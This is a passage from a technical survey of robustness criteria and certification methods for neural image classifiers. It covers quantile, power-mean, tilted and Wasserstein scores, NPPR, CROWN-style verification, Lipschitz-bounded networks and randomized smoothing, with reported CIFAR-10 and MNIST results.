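| Ordinary | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Quantile, $\rho=0.1$ | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, $\rho=0.01$ | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Training for the 90th percentile gave the lowest loss at that percentile, and training for the 99th gave the lowest loss on the worst camera. Unexpectedly, both also lowered the mean. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be too few to represent the population, or that the test cameras were harder than the training ones. On a set of molecules with 43,793 test environments, ordinary training had the lowest mean loss, 0.051 compared with 0.053 for quantile training at $\rho=0.01$. But quantile training reduced the loss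 in the worst environment from 16.04 to 7.16.

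## Other scales between the mean and the maximum

The quantile loss does not depend on how large the losses above its cutoff are, while CVaR averages only the losses above it. Power means and exponentially tilted losses use all the losses but give the large ones extra weight. Other criteria allow the noise distribution to vary and measure the loss under the least favourable one within some limit.

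### Power means of the loss

Rice and colleagues raise each loss to a power $q$, take the mean, and then take the $q$th root:

$$M_q=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathfrak{r}}\big[L(\delta)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

Here $q$ is an exponent, unrelated to the failure probability $q(x,y)$. At $q=1$, the formula gives the mean loss. As $q$ grows, $M_q$ approaches the maximum loss, ignoring changes with zero probability. In the toy case, $M_q$ is 0.116 at $q=1$, 0.29 at $q=2$, 4.0 at $q=10$ and 7.5 at $q=100$, compared with a maximum of 8.

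When a share $s$ of the changes has loss $\ell$ and these losses dominate the sum, $M_q$ is about $\ell\,s^{1/q}$. The ten failures have $\ell=8$ and $s=0.001$, so at $q=10$ the power mean is about $8\times0.001^{1/10}=4.0$. Rarity matters less as $q$ increases, because $s^{1/q}$ approaches 1. If the failures were a thousand times rarer, the power mean would halve at $q=10$ but fall only from 7.5 to 7.0 at $q=100$.

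Rice and colleagues point out that a power mean can be useful where the maximum is meaningless. For example, Gaussian noise has no size limit, so the worst change it can produce may be arbitrarily far from the original image. A power mean gives such distant changes very little weight.

### Why plain sampling fails at large powers

The obvious way to estimate a power mean is to draw random changes and apply the formula to their losses. With 500 draws in the toy case, there is a 61% chance of drawing none of the ten failures, and in that case the estimate at $q=10$ is about 0.6. If the draws include exactly one failure, the estimate is 4.3, close to the true value of 4.0.

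At very large powers, the estimate nearly equals the largest loss drawn. With 500 draws at $q=1{,}000$, the two differ by at most 0.6%. Plain sampling then amounts to an attack by random guessing, which works badly in 3,072 dimensions.

Rice and colleagues instead use path sampling, a method from physics that moves gradually from ordinary noise to noise concentrated on high losses. For each $t$ between 0 and $q$, let $p_t$ be the distribution with density proportional to $L(\delta)^t$ times the density of $\mathfrak{r}$. In the toy case, the failing changes make up 0.1% of $p_t$ at $t=0$, 7% at $t=1$, 77% at $t=2$ and 98% at $t=3$.

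The derivative of $\log\mathbb{E}[L^t]$ with respect to $t$ is the mean of $\log L$ under $p_t$. At $t=0$ the logarithm is zero, so integrating from 0 to $q$ gives

$$\log M_q=\frac1q\int_0^q \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_t}\big[\log L(\delta)\big]\,dt.$$

The power mean is therefore the geometric mean of losses sampled evenly along the path. The low losses near the start keep it below the maximum. When high losses are rarer, the sampled losses stay low for more of the path.

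The remaining problem is to draw samples from $p_t$. Rice and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the change as a moving particle:

1. Start with a random change and $t=0$.
2. Give the change a random momentum.
3. Move it in several small steps. At each step, the gradient of $\log L$, multiplied by $t$, pushes it towards higher losses. If a number in the image would pass its limit, reflect it back like a ball off a wall.
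4. Accept or reject the new position with a probability that corrects for errors from the finite step size. After a rejection, return to the old position.
5. Record the loss, raise $t$ by a fixed amount, and repeat from step 2 until $t$ reaches $q$.
6. Take the geometric mean of the recorded losses.

At $t=0$ the gradient has no influence, so the change wanders at random. At large $t$ the procedure resembles PGD with added noise.

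### What the estimates show

The table gives the results of Rice and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.03:

| Training | Method | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1{,}000$ | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Plain sampling | 0.453 | 0.787 | 1.153 | 1.216 | 18.142 |
| Ordinary | Path sampling | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Noise | Plain sampling | 0.405 | 0.532 | 0.717 | 0.756 | 14.240 |
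| Noise | Path sampling | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | Plain sampling | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 1.411 |
| Adversarial | Path sampling | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

All three methods used about 500 steps per image, although steps that use gradients need more computation. Plain sampling used 500 draws, path sampling used 50 samples with ten moves each, and the attack used ten runs of 50 steps each.

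For the ordinarily trained network at $q=1{,}000$, plain sampling gives 1.216, path sampling 4.991 and the attack 18.142. Much of the gap between path sampling and the attack may be real, because in 3,072 dimensions the power mean at $q=1{,}000$ can still be far below the maximum. Suppose the loss is near 18 only where every number in the image has moved in the attack's direction. A random change does this with probability $2^{-3072}$, or about one in $10^{925}$, and a region that small would give a power mean of only about 2.2.

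The path-sampling figure is probably somewhat too low as well, because its first sample is always ordinary noise. If the loss there is 0.0001 and later losses are around 5, that one sample among 50 lowers the geometric mean by about a fifth.

The estimation method can change which network looks better. At $q=1{,}000$, plain sampling gives nearly equal values for the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks, 0.756 and 0.761, while path sampling gives 3.140 and 0.796. With path sampling, the noise-trained network is better at $q=10$ and the adversarially trained one is better at $q=100$, so the choice between them depends on how much weight rare high losses deserve.

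Plain sampling does much better when the change has only a few parameters. Rice and colleagues also tested flips, small rotations, scaling and cropping, using a random walk because they could not compute gradients for these changes. For an ordinarily trained network at $q=1{,}000$, plain sampling gave 3.865 and path sampling 4.889. The highest losses they found averaged 5.625.

Training on a power mean is harder than measuring one, because every update needs a new estimate. On MNIST, the loss under attack was 1.646 after training at $q=1{,}000$ with path sampling, 3.488 with plain sampling, 11.649 after ordinary training and 0.270 after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues found that the computation required was a serious obstacle.

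### The exponentially tilted loss

The tilted loss uses an exponential instead of a power:

$$T_t=\frac1t\log\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathfrak{r}}\big[e^{tL(\delta)}\big].$$

It approaches the mean as $t$ goes to 0 and the maximum as $t$ goes to infinity, again ignoring changes with zero probability. In the toy case it is 0.12 at $t=0.1$, 1.41 at $t=1$ and 7.3 at $t=10$. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) identifies it with the entropic risk that Howard and Matheson studied in 1972, long before the formula was used to train neural networks.

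*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) applies this formula to the losses on different training examples. A positive $t$ gives more weight to examples with high losses. A negative $t$ gives them less, which helps when some labels are wrong. Robey and colleagues apply the same formula to the losses under random changes to a single input.

With the cross-entropy loss, $e^{L}$ is the reciprocal of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The tilted loss at $t=1$ is therefore the negative logarithm of that probability's harmonic mean, while the ordinary mean loss is the negative logarithm of its geometric mean. In the toy case, the harmonic mean is 24% and the geometric mean is 89%.

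Li and colleagues show that training on the tilted loss weights each gradient in proportion to $e^{tL}$. At $t=1$ in the toy case, the ten failing changes receive 73% of the weight, although they are 0.1% of the changes. At $t=10$, a change with a loss of 18 would get about $10^{74}$ times the weight of one with a loss of 1, so a single noisy copy could determine the whole update. Robey and colleagues report that the gradient becomes unstable at large $t$.

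### Whether a power or a tilt guarantees anything

Robey and colleagues also object that neither $q$ nor $t$ has a clear relationship to the robustness of the resulting network, which makes them hard to choose or interpret. A customer would learn very little from a power mean below 0.3 at $q=10$, but could interpret a tolerance of one failure in a thousand.

It is possible to convert one statement into the other. Markov's inequality gives

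$$\mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim\mathfrak{r}}\big(L(\delta)\ge u\big)\le\Big(\frac{M_q}{u}\Big)^q.$$

If the network mislabels an input, it gives the correct class a probability of at most 50%, so the cross-entropy loss is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A power mean of 0.3 at $q=10$ therefore guarantees that at most about one in 4,300 random changes causes a failure.

This guarantee is often too loose to use. In the toy case, only one change in 1,000 causes a failure, but those failures are severe enough to raise the power mean at $q=10$ to 4.0, so the inequality gives no limit on how often failures occur.

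Li and colleagues similarly convert the tilted loss into an upper bound on the quantile loss at tolerance $\rho$ by adding $\ln(1/\rho)/t$. The $t$ that makes this bound tightest gives entropic value at risk, which was far above the quantile loss in the toy case. They also derive a bound called tilted value at risk, which is never looser than entropic value at risk and is sometimes tighter than CVaR.

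The objection is therefore too strong if it means that the two settings imply no guarantee, but it holds in practice, because someone who wants to limit the failure rate can measure it directly. A power mean or tilted loss is more useful to someone who also cares how confidently the network makes its mistakes.

Neither criterion did well as a training objective in Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. They chose $q$ for the power mean from 10, 100 and 1,000, and $t$ for tilted training from six values between 0.1 and 50. At $\rho=0.01$, quantile accuracy was 74.76% for power-mean training and 76.46% for tilted training, compared with 79.17% for ordinary training. Accuracy under attack was only 3.24% for power-mean training and 8.93% for tilted training, compared with 1.25% for ordinary training. On MNIST, power-mean training had higher quantile accuracy than ordinary training, at 98.23%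 compared with 96.66%. These comparisons test the training procedures as much as the criteria, since a poor estimate of the power mean would also produce a poor network.

### Non-parametric probabilistic robustness

All these scores assume a noise distribution, but the tilted loss also protects against a wrong guess. Li and colleagues give an equivalent formula:

$$T_t=\max_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim Q}\big[L(\delta)\big]-\frac1t\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\mathfrak{r})\Big\}.$$

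The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}$, measures how far a distribution $Q$ departs from the assumed noise $\mathfrak{r}$. The tilted loss is thus the maximum, over all distributions $Q$, of the mean loss minus a penalty for departing from $\mathfrak{r}$. In the toy case at $t=1$, the least favourable $Q$ puts 73% of its probability on the ten failures. The mean loss under this $Q$ is 5.85 and the penalty is 4.44, so the tilted loss is 1.41.

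Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, use a family of allowed distributions instead of a penalty. For a family $\mathcal{P}$ on the perturbation set, their score for one input is

$$\mathrm{NPPR}(x,y)=\inf_{\omega\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim\omega}\big(h(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

The lowest probabilistic robustness (PR) over a family of distributions is at least worst-case robustness and at most the PR under any one distribution in the family. The upper bound holds because the minimum includes that distribution. For a single input, worst-case robustness is 1 if every allowed change leaves the label correct and 0 otherwise. If it is 1, every distribution gives a PR of 1, and if it is 0, no PR can be lower. Averaging over inputs preserves both inequalities.

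If the family contains every distribution, NPPR equals worst-case robustness. Allowing only smooth distributions makes little difference when the changes that cause failure fill even a tiny volume, because a narrow smooth distribution can fit inside that volume. The score therefore depends almost entirely on which distributions the assessor allows.

Wang and colleagues allow mixtures of a few Gaussian distributions. A small network takes features of the image, its label or both, and outputs the mixture's parameters. The method draws samples of 128 or 256 numbers, enlarges them smoothly to the image's size, and squeezes them into the perturbation set. Training adjusts the small network so that the samples reduce the classifier's margin between the correct class and the strongest wrong one. The final score is the share of fresh samples that the classifier still labels correctly.

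The table shows their results for ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks with changes of up to 16/255, counting only images that each network labels correctly without noise:

| Network | Uniform noise (%) | Gaussian noise (%) | Learned noise, NPPR (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 97.21 | 95.28 | 76.29 | 0.00 |
| ResNet50 | 94.94 | 92.42 | 86.84 | 0.00 |
| VGG16 | 93.36 | 89.08 | 74.53 | 0.00 |
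| WideResNet50 | 96.25 | 94.20 | 81.32 | 0.01 |

NPPR lies between the other scores, as the proof implies, and it changes the ranking of the networks. ResNet18 does best under uniform noise but comes third under learned noise, while ResNet50 moves from third to first. Learned noise is much less harmful at smaller perturbation limits. At 8/255, for example, ResNet18's NPPR is 90.98%, compared with 99.30% under uniform noise.

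These estimates are probably too high, because they depend on how well the search finds harmful noise. Noise that may depend on the image includes noise that ignores it, so allowing that dependence can't raise the true minimum. Wang and colleagues prove this, but their ResNet18 estimates at 16/255 contradict it. The estimate rose from 73.25% for noise that ignores both image and label to 84.17% for noise that depends only on the image. It also rose from 64.88% for noise that depends only on the label to 76.27% for noise that depends on both. The search must have missed the true minimum by more than ten points in both image-dependent cases.

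Better searches find lower values. On a small subset of CIFAR-10, the estimate with three Gaussian components fell from 39% after 100 rounds of fitting to 25% after 500. The main experiments used 50 rounds. On the full data, skipping the enlargement step and choosing the noise at full resolution lowered the label-dependent score from 64.88% to 36.92%. Wang and colleagues left this version out of their main experiments because it was unstable and took a lot of computation. Their method gives a more conservative estimate than assuming uniform noise, but it doesn't guarantee a lower bound, just as surviving an attack doesn't prove worst-case robustness.

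The family can also omit disturbances that matter. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, ResNet18 kept 53% of its clean accuracy under the learned noise but only 34% under mild motion blur. The blur may change some pixels by more than 16/255, in which case no distribution in the family could represent it.

The 50 rounds of noise fitting took about an hour on one graphics card for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The evaluation then took 4 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for AutoAttack.

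Wang and colleagues compare NPPR with power means and conclude that it isn't just another intermediate score. Their figures only weakly support this, because power means of the loss rise as robustness worsens, while NPPR falls. The better argument is that a power mean uses one assumed distribution, whereas NPPR allows for uncertainty about the distribution.

### Wasserstein robustness

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, limit the average size of the changes across images instead of the size of each one. An attacker may turn each image $x$ into an altered image $x'$ as long as

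$$\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\|x'-x\|^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}\le\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is a budget, and the left-hand side is a power mean of the distances. This condition limits the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn the original collection of images into the altered one. The score is the lowest accuracy the attacker can cause, and it equals clean accuracy when $\delta=0$. When $p$ is infinite, every image has the same limit $\delta$, and the score is the usual worst-case accuracy.

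At any finite $p$, the attacker can move images close to the decision boundary less and move others further. Suppose four images have their nearest errors at distances 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 3, and $\delta=1$. With a separate limit for each image, the attacker can cause errors on only the first two. With $p=2$, the squared distances can total at most 4. Errors on the first three require $0.25+0.64+1.44=2.33$, so accuracy falls from 50% to 25% if each image must move as a whole. For the same $\delta$, a finite $p$ is therefore at least as strict as the usual worst case, so this scale extends beyond the maximum.

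Bai and colleagues tested this on networks from RobustBench. At 8/255, average accuracy was 57.66% under AutoAttack and 45.46% under their attack with $p=2$. Their attack used a loss that becomes zero once the network mislabels an image, to avoid wasting budget on images already mislabeled. With cross-entropy instead, accuracy was 61.32%, higher than under AutoAttack. An attacker with the shared budget can always do at least as well as one with separate limits, so the higher accuracy reflects a weak search.

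They also show that, for small budgets, the worst mean loss rises by about $\delta$ times a power mean of the gradient sizes across images, with power $p/(p-1)$. If two images have gradients of size 1 and 7, the ordinary limit gives their mean, 4, and $p=2$ gives their root mean square, 5, so sharing the budget makes the loss rise 25% faster in this case.

Estimates of accuracy under attack based on the formula take about half a second per 100 images on a ResNet-18, compared with 175 seconds for AutoAttack. But the formula is accurate only for small changes. At 8/255, some of the estimated lower bounds were higher than the accuracy left after an actual attack.

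Wasserstein robustness also applies without an attacker, when the images in use differ from the test images by varying amounts. However, $\delta$ is difficult to choose. Bai and colleagues cite a general bound on the distance between a sample of $N$ images and the whole population. The bound shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions, so halving it for CIFAR-10 would take $2^{3072}$ times as many images. Better bounds require further assumptions about the network and the data.

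### The scales compared

| Criterion | Setting | End points | Computation | Meaning of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile loss | Tolerance $\rho$ | Median at $\rho=0.5$, maximum at $\rho=0$ | Random draws to measure, CVaR to train | The loss exceeds this value on at most a share $\rho$ of random changes |
| Power mean | Power $q$ | Mean at $q=1$, maximum as $q\to\infty$ | Random draws at small $q$, path sampling at large $q$ | No direct meaning as a failure rate, but implies a loose limit on it |
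| Tilted loss | Tilt $t$ | Mean as $t\to0$, maximum as $t\to\infty$ | Weighted random draws, unstable in training at large $t$ | Highest mean loss after a penalty for departing from the assumed noise |
| NPPR | Family of noise distributions | PR with one distribution, worst-case robustness with all | Fitting harmful noise to the network | Lowest share of correct labels under any noise in the family, if the search finds it |
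| Wasserstein accuracy | Budget $\delta$ and order $p$ | Clean accuracy at $\delta=0$, usual worst-case accuracy at $p=\infty$ | An attack that shares its budget across images | Lowest accuracy when the average size of the changes is limited |

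## Whether certificates are conservative because of the criterion or the proof

Certified accuracy can be low because the worst-case criterion is strict or because the proof is too weak to certify some robust images. A better verifier can raise certified accuracy only by certifying more of those images.

Two subtractions roughly separate the effect of the criterion from the effect of the proof. Accuracy under random noise minus accuracy under attack estimates the effect of the stricter criterion. Accuracy under attack minus certified accuracy gives the share of images that the attack didn't break and the verifier didn't certify. Some of these images are robust but the verifier couldn't prove it, and others are fragile but the attack failed.

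Melis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results from the first section allow both subtractions if clean accuracy is used in place of accuracy under noise. The substitution should matter little, since noise lowered the accuracy of Robey and colleagues' adversarially trained network by only 0.23 points.

| Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified | Gap from the criterion | Unsettled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
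| Adversarial (PGD) | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 | about 32 | about 42 |
| Designed for proofs | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 | about 17 | 0.85 |

The criterion accounts for 95% of the gap between clean and certified accuracy for the network designed for proofs. For the adversarially trained network, more than half of the gap could come from either the criterion or the proof.

### A safe network that fails its proof

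A small example shows how a proof can fail on a network that makes no errors. A hidden unit computes a weighted sum and then usually applies the ReLU function, $\mathrm{relu}(z)=\max(z,0)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with one input $x$ and two hidden units, $a$ and $b$, both computing $\mathrm{relu}(x)$. The output is $a-b+0.5$, and the label is correct if the output is above zero. Since $a$ and $b$ are always equal, the output is always 0.5.

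Interval bounds, the simplest method of proof, compute a range of values for each unit, layer by layer. If $x$ is between $-1$ and 1, then $a$ and $b$ are each between 0 and 1. The lowest output consistent with those ranges is $0-1+0.5=-0.5$ and the highest is $1-0+0.5=1.5$. This range includes negative numbers, so the proof fails. An output of $-0.5$ would need $a=0$ and $b=1$ at the same time, which is impossible, but interval bounds don't detect this because they track each unit's range separately.

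These errors accumulate with depth. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives an example of a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each. Its true output range is $-33$ to 18.9, but interval bounds give $-56$ to 32.

Training can make interval bounds much more accurate. Certified training computes the highest loss that the intervals allow and adjusts the weights to lower it, which favours networks whose intervals stay narrow. But Melis and colleagues report that training on tighter bounds consistently gives worse results. They cite Jovanović and colleagues' explanation that tighter bounds make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimize. The best current methods therefore combine interval bounds with adversarial training. In Melis and colleagues'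 version, AD-CERT, the network also learns to give attacked images the same class probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives the clean ones.

### Linear bounds

CROWN, a widely used verification method, replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one that is never below it and one that is never above it. If a unit's weighted sum $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, then

$$\alpha z\ \le\ \mathrm{relu}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},$$

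for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Unlike intervals, the lines preserve the dependence on the input. In the small example, $a\ge\alpha x$ and $b\le 0.5x+0.5$, so the output is at least $(\alpha-0.5)x$. With $\alpha=0$ the lowest possible value is $-0.5$, no better than with intervals. With $\alpha=0.5$ the bound is 0 for every $x$. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for the best slopes by gradient ascent. Even so, a bound of 0 falls just short of a proof, because the output has to be above zero.

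For a larger network, CROWN starts at the output and replaces one layer at a time until it has a linear function of the input, $A\cdot x+d$, that is never above the true output. If each number in the input $x_0$ can move by at most $\varepsilon$, the lowest value of that function is

$$A\cdot x_0+d-\varepsilon\,\|A\|_1,$$

where $\|A\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in $A$. In Marzari and colleagues' two-input network, CROWN gives a range of $-42$ to 24.3, which removes more than half of the interval method's excess at each end. The bounds can be closer still on a shallow network. For one MNIST image and a network with two layers of 1,024 units, one class score truly ranges from 36.94 to 39.06, and α-CROWN gives 36.38 to 39.45.

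### Exact verification

Branching on the sign of $x$ removes the remaining error in the small example. If $x$ is at most 0, both units are zero and the output is 0.5. If $x$ is at least 0, both units equal $x$, so the output is $x-x+0.5=0.5$. Each ReLU is linear within each case, so the linear bounds are exact.

A verifier does the same with larger networks. It looks for units whose weighted sum could be either positive or negative, splits one of them into two cases, and bounds each case separately. It drops the cases it has proved and splits the rest again, stopping early if it finds a counterexample. With enough time, this procedure settles every image, but 100 undecided units allow up to $2^{100}$ cases, about $10^{30}$. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Katz and colleagues that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it in time polynomial in the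 size of the network. A verifier can split the input range instead, which works when there are few inputs, but halving the range of every number in a CIFAR-10 image gives $2^{3072}$ cases.

The results that Marzari and colleagues report for the verifier α,β-CROWN show the difference in scale. On 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with five inputs and 300 units, it settled every case in 26 seconds. On 24 cases for an image classifier with 17 convolutional layers, it proved 15, found counterexamples for three and left six unsettled after 200 seconds each.

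α,β-CROWN also came first of 13 tools in this year's verification competition, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It combines optimized linear bounds with branching and adds further constraints, called cutting planes, that rule out impossible combinations of values. The competition gives 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and deducts 150 for a wrong answer, so one mistake cancels fifteen successes.

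The correct answer can be unclear when an output is very close to zero, because computers round numbers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would count as right. Since 2026, a counterexample must stay strictly within the allowed inputs. If its output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the organizers don't count the result against tools that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues call this rule a compromise, because borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

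### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Another approach is to build networks that are easy to certify from the start. A function's Lipschitz constant $L$ is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. If a network has a known $L$, the gap between its two highest class scores gives a certificate immediately. No change of Euclidean length up to

$$\frac{\text{highest score}-\text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

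can alter the label. One pass through the network is enough to compute this, with no separate verifier.

The usual way to bound $L$ is to multiply the layers' constants, but the result is often far too high. In the small example, each layer can stretch a change by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2. With an output of 0.5, the certified distance is $0.5/2=0.25$, even though no change to the input affects the output. Like intervals, this method doesn't account for the two units cancelling.

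Designers therefore keep each layer's constant at 1, often with weight matrices that preserve lengths, and train the network to keep its class scores far apart. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. In an ordinary network, the correct class led by 10.2, but the lead disappeared at a distance of about 0.07. The Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified distance of about 0.24, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.34 under its formula.

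*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) gives 78.1% as the best certified accuracy for such networks on CIFAR-10, for changes of Euclidean length up to 0.141. This figure is not directly comparable with 35.84%, because the perturbation sets are very different. Moving every number in an image by 8/255 gives a change of length 1.74, about twelve times 0.141. If each number can change by up to a fixed amount, a guarantee at 0.141 covers all the resulting images only when that amount is at most about 0.65/255.

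The approach also excludes some common designs, such as attention layers, the core of the transformer networks behind language models, because they have no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have proposed several modified attention layers, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Errors in the certifier can make a certificate overstate robustness. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference software for one well-known method. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, but an attack found more failures within that distance than the certificate allowed. A standard algorithm for estimating how much a layer stretches its input can also cause this problem, because it approaches the true value from below and gives an underestimate if it stops early.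 If $L$ is 10% too low as a result, the certified distance is 11% too high.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed a certificate that works with any network, because it uses only the labels the network gives to noisy copies of an image. The method, randomized smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to many copies and returns the most common label. If a share $p$ of the copies, more than half, would get that label, then no change shorter than

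$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result of the vote. For $p=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.25$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and $R$ is 0.58.

The formula comes from the flat boundary described earlier. If the boundary is at distance $r$, the share of copies classified correctly is $\Phi(r/\sigma)$. Moving the image a distance $R$ towards the boundary lowers this share to $\Phi((r-R)/\sigma)$, which stays above one half until $R=r$. For a given $p$, a flat boundary is the least favourable shape, so with any other shape the vote stays the same for at least that distance.

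The certificate covers the voting classifier, not the original network. If 1% of the noisy copies get a wrong label, the original network might make an error very close to the image or on the image itself. The theorem that Ford and colleagues used implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.58 of an error by the original network, and 0.58 is also the certified minimum distance from the image to an error by the vote. Relying on the certificate therefore requires using the vote in practice, which multiplies the computation for every prediction.

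Nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so the certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. Jung and Szyller used 100 noisy copies to pick the class and another 10,000 to find a lower limit for $p$, with a 0.1% chance that the true value is below that limit. If the limit is under one half, the classifier gives no answer. At $\sigma=0.25$, 9,900 correct copies out of 10,000 certify a distance of 0.55, instead of the 0.58 that would follow if $p$ were known to be 0.99. Even if all 10,000 copies are correct, the certified distance is only 0.80, and using ten times as many copies would raise it to just 0.95.

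Stronger noise extends the range but makes the images harder to classify. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, a 2026 paper on a method called HyCAS, reports 85.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 44.3% certified accuracy at a distance of 0.75, with $\sigma$ at either 0.25 or 0.5. At a distance of 2, the stronger noise raises certified accuracy from 8.52% to 12.5%. The voting formula alone can't produce the 8.52%, because certifying a distance of 2 at $\sigma=0.25$ would require fewer than one error in $10^{15}$ noisy copies, a rate far too low to establish by sampling.

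### Proofs about most changes

Some proofs relax the criterion itself and cover almost all random changes instead of every change. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, start from CROWN's linear function $A\cdot x+d$, which is never above the lead of the correct class over a chosen wrong class. Let $m$ be its value at the original image. If each number in the image moves independently and symmetrically by at most $\varepsilon$, then a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

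$$\mathbb{P}(\text{the correct class stays ahead})\ \ge\ 1-\exp\!\Big(-\frac{m^2}{2\varepsilon^2\|A\|_2^2}\Big)$$

when $m$ is positive. Here $\|A\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of $A$.

A guarantee for 99.99% of random changes therefore requires $m$ to be at least $4.3\,\varepsilon\|A\|_2$, while the worst-case proof requires more than $\varepsilon\|A\|_1$. If the weights in $A$ are distributed like normal draws over 3,072 inputs, $\|A\|_1$ is about 44 times $\|A\|_2$. For a fixed linear function, relaxing the criterion from all changes to 99.99% of them would then allow changes about ten times as large.

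The actual gains were much smaller. The certified limit on $\varepsilon$ grew by up to 79% on MNIST networks, but by only 16% and 11% on two CIFAR-10 networks. Relaxing the criterion further barely helped. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, the limit was 0.00264 when 99.99% of changes had to be safe and 0.00265 when only 5% did.

This happens because a larger $\varepsilon$ widens each hidden unit's range, which makes CROWN's lines looser. Slightly beyond the certified limit, $m$ falls below zero, and the linear function can no longer guarantee the correct label even for the unchanged image. On these networks, certificates are conservative far more because the proof is weak than because the criterion is strict.

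Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, also prove a minimum probability of a correct output, but by a different route. They choose an ellipsoid that contains the random input with probability at least $p$ and prove that every input inside it is safe. The proof describes each ReLU by quadratic constraints and solves a convex optimization problem. If only the mean and covariance of the input are known, the ellipsoid is

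$$(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\ \le\ \frac{n}{1-p},$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs. It can be smaller if the input is known to be Gaussian.

This method is extremely conservative for images because its proof must rule out errors everywhere in a very large region, even though the criterion allows rare failures. With 3,072 inputs and $p=0.99$, the Gaussian ellipsoid extends 57 standard deviations in every direction, including toward the nearest error. If the boundary were flat, 2.33 would be enough. The version for unknown distributions extends 554 standard deviations.

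Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, extends this work to the average over the worst share $\varepsilon$ of outcomes, where $\varepsilon$ is a probability. This average must stay on the safe side under every distribution with a given mean and covariance, so the proof limits how severe failures are as well as how often they occur. The method also allows input regions with flat sides. For an ellipsoid of fixed shape centred on a mean of zero, Kishida shows that the condition gives exactly Fazlyab and colleagues' region with $p=1-\varepsilon$, so limiting the tail average does not change the region's size.

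Kishida tested the method on 8-by-8-pixel digits with a network of 32 hidden units. The inputs came from six distributions, each with the mean and covariance of real images of the digit 6. With normally distributed inputs, the network was always right, and the correct class led by an average of 4.28 in the worst fifth of cases. With inputs from the heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution, the network was right 94.3% of the time, and the average lead in the worst fifth was $-0.092$. If the guarantee applies to this lead for every distribution with the same mean and covariance, it should rule out a negative value. The proof constrains a quadratic expression in the class scores instead, which may explain the mismatch.

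### Proofs with a chance of error

Relaxing the proof is different from relaxing the criterion. The 99.99% in *PROVEN* is the share of random changes that are safe, and the proof of that share is certain. Marzari and colleagues aim to cover every change, but accept up to a 1% chance that the certificate is wrong.

Their method, PT-LiRPA, replaces the guaranteed ranges of the hidden units with ranges estimated from samples:

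1. Draw random inputs from the perturbation set, 350,000 in most of the experiments, and run them through the network.
2. Record the lowest and highest value of each hidden unit's weighted sum.
3. Widen each range by an amount estimated from the spacing of the most extreme values.
4. Use these ranges to draw CROWN's lines, and continue as usual.

In the two-input network, this raises the lower bound from $-42$ to $-34.9$, close to the true minimum of $-33$.

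Step 3 extends the guarantee to every change, but only if the values near each unit's extremes follow the pattern that extreme value theory predicts. Without this step, the guarantee covers only a chosen share of the changes, such as 99.9%, so it relaxes the criterion too.

The table compares how much each compromise increases the certified limit on $\varepsilon$. The two papers used different sets of ten images, and each gain is relative to CROWN on the same set.

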